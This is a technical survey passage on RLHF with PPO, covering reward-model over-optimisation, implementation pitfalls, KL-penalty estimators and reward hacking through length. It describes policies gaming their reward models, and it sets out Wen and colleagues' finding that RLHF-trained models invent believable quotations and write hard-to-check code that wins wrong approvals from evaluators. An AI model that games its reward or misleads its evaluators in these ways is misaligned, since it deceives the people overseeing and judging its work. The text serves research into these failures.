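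The size of the policy had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from training, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gaps between proxy and gold scores were nearly identical. This was surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's faults sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the authors warned that models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately could break the pattern.

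"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, which was its most awkward result for standard practice. Most of its PPO experiments used no penalty, but one set varied the penalty's strength, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so it worked like stopping the run early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

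The KL penalty still has some use, since a policy that settles down is easier to manage than one that someone must stop at the right moment. But in this experiment it did not produce a better policy for the same amount of change from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings, which they had mostly left at their defaults. PPO also limits each update in its own way, and this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

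They also used the RL formula to estimate the benefit of fresh reward models. If a team covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. In the invented example, using two stages instead of one would add 0.94 at $d = 2.72$. This estimate assumes that every new reward model has the same coefficients and that distances add up across stages. It fails for very many stages, because the formula breaks down when each stage is very short.

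### Why high scores contain errors

Suppose each response's proxy score is its true quality plus an error unrelated to quality, and the errors average zero over all responses. A response can score highly because it is good, overrated, or a bit of both. Selecting by score therefore favours overrated responses as well as good ones, so the average error among the highest-scoring responses is above zero.

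If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent, normally distributed and average zero, the expected quality of a response with score $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\;\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the variance of quality is 1 and the variance of the error is 0.5, a response with a score of 3 has an expected quality of 2 and an expected error of 1. This requires neither cheating nor a policy with any information about the reward model's mistakes.

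PPO amplifies errors in the same way. Ziegler and colleagues gave the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta_{\text{KL}}$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta_{\text{KL}}}.$$

The exponent includes any error in the score. For Reddit summaries the weight was 0.03. If the reward model overrates a summary by 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation on their scale, the optimal policy makes that summary $e^{0.1/0.03} \approx 28$ times as likely as an equally good one with a correct score. In their tests, PPO stopped well short of this optimum, which limits both the damage and the benefit.

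However, this argument does not explain the fall in quality that defines over-optimisation. With independent normal errors, the expected quality of the chosen responses falls increasingly behind their scores but keeps rising. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors in their experiments must break these assumptions. Their preferred explanation was that optimisation leads the policy to produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better in every comparison the reward model learned from, it will go on rewarding length even when the answers are already far too long. They linked ordinary selection for noise to $\alpha$, because it makes the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score, and errors on unfamiliar text mostly to $\beta$, because these errors bring the gold score down.

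One prompt from their best-of-$n$ experiments shows how selecting by proxy score can favour a worse response. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy reward model had 12 million parameters. At $n = 10$ the winning response was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At $n = 100$ the winner was a confused sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on individual prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

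### What the synthetic gold standard leaves out

The same riddle also shows the main weakness of the method. At $n = 30{,}000$, the winning answer described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. Like any reward model, the gold model makes mistakes, and the experiment treats all of them as ground truth.

The curves measure how far a small reward model departs from a larger one. They don't measure the gap between the larger model and the people whose choices it learned, or the gap between those choices and what people wanted. The copying summarisers are an example of the second gap. Gao and colleagues called this omission the main limitation of their work. Human contractors also often disagree, whereas in this setup the higher gold score always won. The gold and proxy reward models all started from GPT-3 models,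 so they may share errors that a human judge would not make, in which case the measured gap is too small.

The general shape of Gao and colleagues' result has held up better than any particular number could. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen human ratings rise and then fall, and Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves in WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web. Zheng and colleagues' 2023 runs, in which reward rose without a matching improvement in human evaluations, are also consistent with the result. Gao and colleagues partly corrected Bai and colleagues' finding that the proxy reward rises in a straight line. They saw the proxy scores bend early in training before settling into a roughly linear rise, and straight-line fits predicted later scores poorly.

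Later research reopened the claims about remedies. In 2023 and 2024, other groups found that ensembles of reward models could reduce over-optimisation, and proved that a KL penalty can fail to protect quality if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Such errors are extremely rare under the normal distribution used in the selection argument.

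## 2023 to early 2024: why open reproductions of PPO kept failing

By 2023 anyone could read how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, but few outside groups could get similar results. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes PPO runs that became unstable and failed even though the team had fine-tuned the policy first and used a KL penalty. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), convergence depended mainly on the right KL weight and batch size. PPO also produced answers of unbounded length on one dataset.

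*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) attributed the failures to small coding choices that papers rarely mention, the difficulty of judging open-ended answers, and slow training. OpenAI had published the code for its 2019 system, but by 2023 some of the data was lost or corrupted, and the code ran only on a machine with eight older 32 GB GPUs. A few groups did succeed, and the experiments partly support the conclusion that PPO was sound and only the implementations were bad.

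### Pattern collapse

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned their Chinese 7-billion-parameter policy on a million instruction examples and then ran PPO on 28,000 prompts, 20,000 about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. With ordinary PPO, the reward rose but the judged quality of the responses did not. They called this "pattern collapse" because the policy had settled into a few ways of writing that the reward model overrated.

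Other measurements showed the collapse more clearly. Responses grew longer, KL divergence rose, and perplexity fell, meaning the policy assigned higher probability to the tokens it wrote. On held-out prompts, the distribution of reward scores kept its shape while training was stable and developed a long tail after the collapse. None of these signs proves harm. Length and perplexity changed similarly early in every run, including the stable ones, which Zheng and colleagues suspected was due to a bias in the reward model.

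Their English reward model had visible faults. For a prompt requesting a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi biscuit, the model gave a higher score to an answer that confidently described a porridge than to one asking for more details. Its accuracy on comparisons was also a poor guide to how well PPO would work with it. After 200 training steps, a reward model was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, but PPO worked worse with the 200-step version.

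### What stabilised training

Zheng and colleagues then tested the common remedies. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made no real difference. Normalising and clipping them did:

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_r},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right),$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. With $\delta = 0.3$, a response two standard deviations above the mean earns 0.3, the same as one that is 0.3 above it. If the scores were normally distributed, about three-quarters of responses would get exactly +0.3 or −0.3, so PPO would learn little more than which responses were better than average. An anomalous score can no longer dominate an update. But the policy's responses kept drifting at this setting, which suggests that clipping only delayed the collapse. Looser clipping gave higher rewards late in training, without better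 human evaluations.

Normalising the scores also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, dividing by it halves the differences between them, so the same $\beta$ makes the penalty twice as strong relative to the score.

Clipping the advantages had a similar effect to clipping the rewards, but it conflicted with clipping in the critic's loss. The team recommended adjusting only the rewards.

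The KL penalty had the largest effect. With a weight of 0.05, training stayed stable for much longer, and responses improved even when the policy had barely moved from the reference model. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, since the aim here was to keep the policy from moving too far from the reference model. A bonus for varied output also stabilised training, but some runs failed after a 10% change in one of its settings. Changing PPO's clipping range had little effect.

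The critic's starting weights mattered less than expected, since initializing the critic from the reward model or from the fine-tuned language model gave similar final results. Training the critic before updating the policy made PPO more stable, because the first advantages were then based on better value estimates. Without supervised fine-tuning of the policy first, PPO severely damaged the model's language.

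The team combined the most effective settings in a recipe called PPO-max:

- It normalises and clips rewards using their past mean and variance, then applies a KL penalty.
- The critic starts from the reward model and trains on its own before PPO begins.
- Gradients and the critic's loss are clipped, and the store of old responses is small.
- The policy also trains on pretraining text, as in InstructGPT.

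PPO-max ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. In human comparisons on English harmlessness prompts, it won 62% of the time and the supervised model won 5%, with the rest ties. On helpfulness prompts, it won 44% and the supervised model won 30%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the English model lost to ChatGPT on 24% of harmlessness prompts, down from 45%, and the Chinese model lost on 29%, down from 37%. PPO also lowered scores on a Chinese knowledge test, but adding pretraining text reduced that drop.

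These comparisons used the supervised model as the baseline, so they show that PPO-max improved the policy but not how much it gained over ordinary PPO. The team chose the settings largely from training curves and acknowledged aiming for stability more than final quality.

### An optimiser with two definitions

For *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software, copied OpenAI's 2019 code as exactly as they could. They matched its learning curves on the style tasks, where responses were 24 tokens long. The most surprising obstacle was Adam, the optimiser that uses gradients to update a network's weights.

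Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. It adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator to prevent division by almost zero. OpenAI had used the TensorFlow software library and most later groups used PyTorch, and the two add the constant at different points. To match PyTorch at update $t$, TensorFlow's constant would have to be

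$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}},$$

where $\beta_2$ controls how slowly the average of squared gradients changes. Suppose $\beta_2$ has its usual value of 0.999, both libraries use a constant of 0.00001, and a weight's first gradient is also 0.00001. PyTorch then moves the weight by 0.5 times the learning rate and TensorFlow by 0.03 times, a sixteenfold difference. The gap closes over the next few thousand updates, but by then the policy may have moved a long way.

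The team replayed OpenAI's recorded responses and rewards through both versions. After two passes, PyTorch's Adam had made one token 1.81 times as likely as before, while the largest increase in OpenAI's run was 1.23 times. The estimated KL divergence between the old and new policies was six times as large as in OpenAI's run. Rewriting Adam to follow TensorFlow's formula brought both measures close to OpenAI's.

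Overly large updates harm the policy first, and larger KL penalties then distort the rewards that the critic has to predict. The smallest GPT-2 model performed about equally well with each library's version of Adam. With the much larger GPT-2 XL, KL divergence spiked, reaching 17.5 nats in one run against a target of 6. Both formulas appear in the original Adam paper, so neither library had a bug.

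The two reproductions also documented smaller details that can upset a run:

| Detail | Model disturbed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, is left on | Policy | The same text gets different probabilities on each pass, so PPO's ratio is not 1 at the start and the KL penalty is unreliable |
| The code samples at one temperature and computes probabilities at another | Policy and reference model | The probabilities describe a different distribution from the one that produced the text; in an informal test KL rose too fast |
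| Padding shifts the positions of real tokens | All four | Each network can give different outputs for the same text |
| The critic's output layer starts with random weights | Critic | The first forecasts, and so the first advantages, contain arbitrary errors |

OpenAI's 2019 code avoided the last problem by setting the critic's output layer to zero, so that every forecast began at zero. Its 2020 system instead initialized the critic from the reward model, as did Huang and colleagues. This gives the critic useful information about the task but can make its first forecasts far too low. The reward model is trained only on its output at the end of a response, and its outputs at other positions were almost always negative. For one summary, they began near −5, although the final score was 0.65.

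Such a critic makes nearly every token look better than expected. PPO implementations reduce the harm by whitening the advantages, which means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes any error shared by all tokens but leaves errors that vary between tokens.

### Summaries that end

Hugging Face also tried OpenAI's 2019 summarisation task. One run took almost four days and cost about $3,000, on a machine rented at $31 an hour. The reward rose, but the team could not reproduce the copying policy that Ziegler and colleagues had reported.

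In 2024, Huang and colleagues successfully reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models, an open family of language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds per size and the same learning rate throughout. Each PPO run used a million responses. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written references nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. PPO made the summaries longer, which may have influenced the judge, but the PPO policies still beat the supervised models when summaries of similar length were compared.

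Much of their advice concerns the end-of-text token. Engineers pad the responses in a batch to equal length, and many reuse the end-of-text token as padding. The code ignores padding during supervised training, so it also ignores the real end of each summary, and the model never learns to stop.

This fault starts in the policy and its reference copy and spreads to the reward model and the critic. The reward model has to score unfinished summaries at a position where its output is meaningless, and the critic learns to predict those scores. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token and gave any response without an end-of-text token a fixed reward of −1.

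The fixed reward works as a penalty only if finished responses usually score above −1. Huang and colleagues show one summary from the supervised model that scored −3.4, so it would have received a higher reward if it had never ended. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, which is based on their implementation, instead subtracts a constant from the score. This always penalizes unfinished responses, but their reward still depends on a meaningless score. With this trainer, a 1-billion-parameter policy won 64.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, compared with 33.0% for the supervised model.

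### Whitened rewards and shorter answers

OpenAI's 2019 code also whitened the rewards for each token, but added their average back afterwards:

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu.$$

Whitening can change more than the scale of the rewards. Take a response of 50 tokens with a final score of 3 and no other rewards. The average reward is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.42. After whitening that preserves the mean, the final reward is 7.06 and every other token has a reward of −0.083. The policy is now penalized for each additional token, although neither the reward model nor the KL penalty has penalized any. If the final score were −3, each of the other tokens would have a reward of 0.083 instead, which would favor longer responses.

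In Huang and colleagues' experiments, reward whitening made summaries shorter and lowered their win rate. The per-token penalty may explain this, at least when average rewards are positive. At similar lengths, policies trained with and without whitening did about equally well, so the main effect was on length. Whitening disturbs the critic first by changing the returns it must predict, and the altered advantages then change the policy. Hugging Face's current trainer leaves reward whitening off by default.

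### When the KL estimate turns negative

The code estimates the KL divergence from the log ratios of the tokens that the policy generated. In a three-token example from Hugging Face, these ratios are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. The negative values are harmless noise if the tokens are sampled from the policy's own distribution, because the average over many responses then approaches the true KL divergence.

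Generation settings can break this condition. Let $q$ be the distribution from which the code actually draws tokens. The average of the estimate is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right] = \text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

When $q$ equals the policy $\pi_\theta$, the last term is zero and the result is the ordinary KL divergence. When $q$ is closer to the reference model than to the policy, the result is negative and has no lower limit. Since the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, a negative estimate increases the reward.

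A minimum response length can cause this. Suppose the policy gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.1, but the generation code blocks that token until the response is long enough. This leaves a probability of 0.1 for all other tokens under the policy and 0.9 under the reference model. If both models divide it among those tokens in the same proportions, every allowed token has a log ratio of $\log(0.1/0.9) = -2.2$. With $\beta = 0.05$, each sampled token adds 0.11 to the reward, and 30 of them add 3.3. For comparison, Huang and colleagues print two PPO summaries that their largest reward model scored at 2.9 and 1.3.

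These false rewards count towards the return of every earlier token. PPO therefore reinforces text that leads to points where the policy would stop but cannot. The critic learns to predict the false rewards as if they reflected real quality. All four networks may be working correctly, because the fault is in the generation code.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* lists top-k sampling, which draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens, as another cause. A policy that spreads its probability more evenly than the reference model can give all $k$ tokens lower probabilities than the reference model does, but sampling still draws only from them. The FAQ's sentence about minimum length reverses the probabilities. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a user quotes a corrected version and a third cause, the code's failure to exclude padding tokens. The remedy is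 to sample from the policy's full distribution, with no minimum length.

In *Unstable PPO training*, another forum user reports a KL estimate of −5,529.82 and an average probability ratio above two quadrillion. The user unsuccessfully tried fixes including a minimum length, which can itself produce a negative KL estimate.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) measures distance with half the squared log ratio, which cannot be negative. In the minimum-length example, this would give 2.4 per token, large enough that an engineer should notice. The estimate would still be wrong, because the tokens would still come from the wrong distribution.

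### What correct code left unsolved

The reproductions show that implementation details caused failures. Hugging Face matched OpenAI's results without changing the PPO algorithm, and a different version of Adam was enough to destabilise training. Libraries then adopted many of the same practices. *OpenRLHF* (2024) lists normalising rewards, initialising the critic from the reward model, and freezing the policy at first while the critic learns. But Lambert notes that popular tools still differ widely in their details.

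The successful summarisation runs also had short responses, of at most 53 tokens. At that length, with $\lambda = 0.95$, the final score has a direct weight of about 0.07 in the first token's advantage, so most of its influence passes through the critic's forecasts. Those forecasts were evidently good enough for summaries. Forecasting over thousands of tokens is much harder, and critics for long reasoning needed pretraining and other changes in 2025.

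PPO could also exploit the reward model when the code was correct. Two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs ended with a KL divergence of about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model. At their penalty weight of 0.05, this subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward, yet both runs had a higher total reward than the others of that size. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run words together without spaces, and in one case ended with a plea for opinions and advice, much like the added question that Stiennon and colleagues' small reward model had wrongly scored highly.

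An implementation error is an unlikely explanation, because the other 1-billion-parameter runs used the same code and settings. The reward model is a more likely cause. At this size it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, while the two larger reward models agreed on 73% and 77%. But the policy, critic and reward model all changed size together, so the experiment cannot isolate the reward model's contribution.

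Researchers often used "instability" for both kinds of failure, which made the two harder to tell apart. In *Stabilizing RLHF with Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) listed reward hacking as an instability alongside the loss of earlier abilities. They proposed countering reward hacking with a model that predicts how far a response's reward exceeds the expected reward, and limiting forgetting by rehearsing selected data.

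*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) provides a cleaner test, using a task in which a language model must combine $N$ numbers to reach a target $K$. Because a program can check the answers exactly, the paper could compare PPO using the true reward with PPO using a learned reward model. With the true reward, performance kept improving, including on unfamiliar puzzles. With the reward model, it improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, as the policy produced answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. PPO could therefore optimise a correct reward on this task, and the decline came from the learned one.

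These puzzles are much simpler than open-ended conversation, and the main runs had no KL penalty. The team tried adding one to the reward-model runs, but a strong penalty held back learning and a weak one let performance decline.

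## 2023 to 2024: the limits of the KL penalty and stronger reward models

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but it does not measure whether a high-scoring response is actually good. In 2023 and 2024, researchers worked out what such a penalty can guarantee and looked for reward models that would be harder to exploit.

### The policy that the penalty favours

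Take a single prompt and write $r(y)$ for the reward model's score of response $y$. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Ziegler and colleagues stated the solution in 2019, and a short calculation shows why it is right. Start from the candidate

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

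where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$. If this expression replaces the score in $J$, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

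With the KL penalty, each extra point of score multiplies a response's odds under the optimal policy by $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to its competitors. Suppose an ordinary answer scores 1 and a strange one scores 3, and the reference model writes the ordinary answer 99% of the time and the strange one 1% of the time. The optimal policy writes the strange answer 7% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 36% with $\beta = 0.5$, and over 99% with $\beta = 0.2$. These percentages are the same whether the two extra points reflect real quality or a mistake by the reward model.

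### When rare errors defeat the penalty

This optimal policy exists only if $Z$ is finite, which depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the score into true quality $V$ and error $X$. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0,$$

meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns behave this way, and a normal distribution does not. With heavy-tailed scores $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$, so even a very strong penalty leaves the objective without a maximum.

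Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target on average while staying within the limit. The proof assumes that the score depends only on the finished text, as it does in RLHF, but not that error and quality are independent. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero must have almost the same average quality as the reference model. A policy can therefore earn an arbitrarily high average score with almost no gain in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

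For example, suppose the reference model produces a response scoring at least $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so its scores have a heavy tail. A new policy raises that probability to $10/t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference model. These responses contribute at least 10 points to the new policy's average score.

| Score $t$ | Frequency under the reference model | Frequency under the new policy | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence if the reference frequency were $e^{-t}$ |
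|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same 10 points falls towards zero as the responses become more extreme. With the light, exponential tail in the last column, it stays near 10 nats. In the bottom row, 999 of every 1,000 responses are still ordinary, so a person reading a sample would probably notice nothing.

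Light-tailed errors lead to a much better outcome, but under stricter conditions. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's average quality grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues use an example to show that unbiased, light-tailed errors are not enough without independence. In it, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. These errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, so the most extreme scores go almost entirely to middling responses.

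To see which kind of tail the scores of real reward models have, they tested a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses generated by Llama 2 7B-chat looked roughly normal, but its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous. They also used an optimisation method to search for token sequences with very high rewards. The highest-scoring one received 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points while its KL divergence from Llama rose by 13 nats, which is very little reward for that much divergence.

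These two reward models appear to be light-tailed, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. This suggests, but does not prove, that their errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues thought the declines Gao and colleagues had measured probably came from dependence between error and quality, but they could not rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models. A bounded reward excludes the heavy-tailed case, and later methods used this property.

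### Charging KL in the reward or in the loss

Training code can estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens in several ways. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a token, the common estimates are

$$K_1 = -\log u, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad K_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

$K_1$ is the log ratio in the InstructGPT reward. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true KL divergence is then 0.14 nats.

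| Estimate | First token | Second token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.14 |
| $K_2$ | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| $K_3$ | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

$K_1$ is right on average but varies widely from token to token. $K_2$ varies less but is slightly wrong on average. $K_3$ is right on average, varies little and is never negative, so it looks like the best choice.

An accurate KL estimate can still push the policy in the wrong direction. The true gradient has two parts, because changing the policy changes both the estimate for each token and the tokens that the policy is likely to write. PPO-based RLHF subtracts the estimate from the reward and treats it as a fixed number, so it captures only the change in which tokens are likely. GRPO, a 2024 method without a critic, adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it, which captures only the change in the estimate for each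 token.

For $K_1$, the first part averages to zero. Subtracting $K_1$ from the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while adding it to the loss gives only noise, with no average pull towards the reference model. $K_3$ gives a biased gradient in both places. In the loss, its pull on a sampled token is proportional to $1-u$, whereas the correct pull is proportional to $-\log u$. If the policy makes a token 100 times as likely as the reference model does, these two values are 0.99 and 4.6. $K_3$ in the loss is therefore weakest against overused tokens, which are the ones the penalty needs to restrain when a policy repeats a rewarded phrase.

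$K_3$ in the reward can do worse. Suppose the reference model gives a token 10 times the policy's probability. Before multiplication by $\beta$, $K_1$ adds 2.3 to the reward, which encourages the policy to use the token more. $K_3$ subtracts 6.7, which discourages a token that the policy already underuses. $K_2$ in the loss gives the correct gradient for each token taken alone, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, relays a recommendation to prefer it to $K_3$. However, $K_2$ in the loss still ignores how a token affects later penalties.

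*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared $K_1$ and $K_3$, each placed in the reward or in the loss, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Training was stable with $K_1$ in the reward and with $K_3$ in the loss. It was unstable with $K_1$ in the loss at several penalty weights, and it collapsed with $K_3$ in the reward. Placing $K_1$ in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, also produced better final models, including on science questions outside the training task. These runs checked answers automatically and used no learned reward model or critic. The mathematics of the gradients carries over to preference-based RLHF, but the ranking of final models may not.

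With PPO, where the KL penalty is applied also affects the critic. A penalty in the reward is part of the returns that the critic must predict, so the critic's target changes as the policy changes. If the penalty is in the loss instead, the critic only has to predict the reward model's score.

### Longer answers

Length was the most commonly reported exploit in this period. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues measured its role by training 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange, and synthetic conversations (RLCD). PPO lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

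To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the team grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so improvements other than length accounted for 2% of the gain. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, where responses were already close to the length limit. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after PPO had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which increased this overlap, the WebGPT share was 15%.

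Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model and rewarded length alone, using $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$ with a target length $L$ for each dataset. OpenAI models simulating human judges compared the resulting responses with the supervised model's.

| Dataset | Win rate with the learned reward model | Win rate with the length reward | Win rate with the length reward and no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
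| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 53% |
| Stack Exchange | 58% | 59% | 58% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 51% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as a trained reward model. The judges may favour long answers too, but this cannot fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the longest of eight responses from the supervised model were longer on average than those trained with the length reward (141 tokens against 118) but had a lower win rate (48% against 56%). The team suggested that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. If so, the penalty helped even with a very poor reward.

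Changes to PPO shortened answers but did not remove the dependence on length. Raising the KL weight from 0.04 to 0.12 shortened WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO answers only 45% of the time. A length penalty stopped the reward from rising on two of the three datasets.

Much of the problem came from the reward models. In the WebGPT data, people preferred the longer answer in only 56% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The pairs it learned most confidently tended to be those in which people preferred the longer answer. Balancing the data by length brought the correlation close to zero, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Balancing worked on Stack Exchange, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On RLCD, balancing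 hardly changed the correlation.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such results to a loss of information. A reward model compresses many aspects of quality into one number, which best preserves the features that are easy to measure. A sound argument and a fabricated one can therefore receive the same score.

### Answers that persuade

A well-defended wrong answer is harder for a reader to spot than padding. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether PPO makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of such arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where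 users compare chatbots. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest unit tests. This imitated human checkers, who usually wrote a few simple tests.

The team then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after PPO. PPO barely changed how often the outputs were correct.

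| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after PPO | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

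Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after PPO, so less careful evaluation doesn't explain the change, at least for the programs. The trained question-answering model invented more believable quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less often. The trained coding model wrote programs that were tangled and hard to read, with fewer helper functions, but passed the evaluators' own tests. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

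Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and disputed how far the experiment's results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. A policy cannot learn to answer correctly without the necessary information, and a reward model without the passage can judge only how plausible an argument sounds. The original team told them that limiting the information was deliberate.

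Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both networks the full passage and used the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the newer model and prompting, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, the runs with the other reward model or the programming runs.

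Wen and colleagues' results with human evaluators still show that PPO can make a policy more persuasive without making it more accurate. But they measured the effect in a setting where the reward model could not check the answer, so its size is not an estimate for RLHF in general.

### Several reward models instead of one

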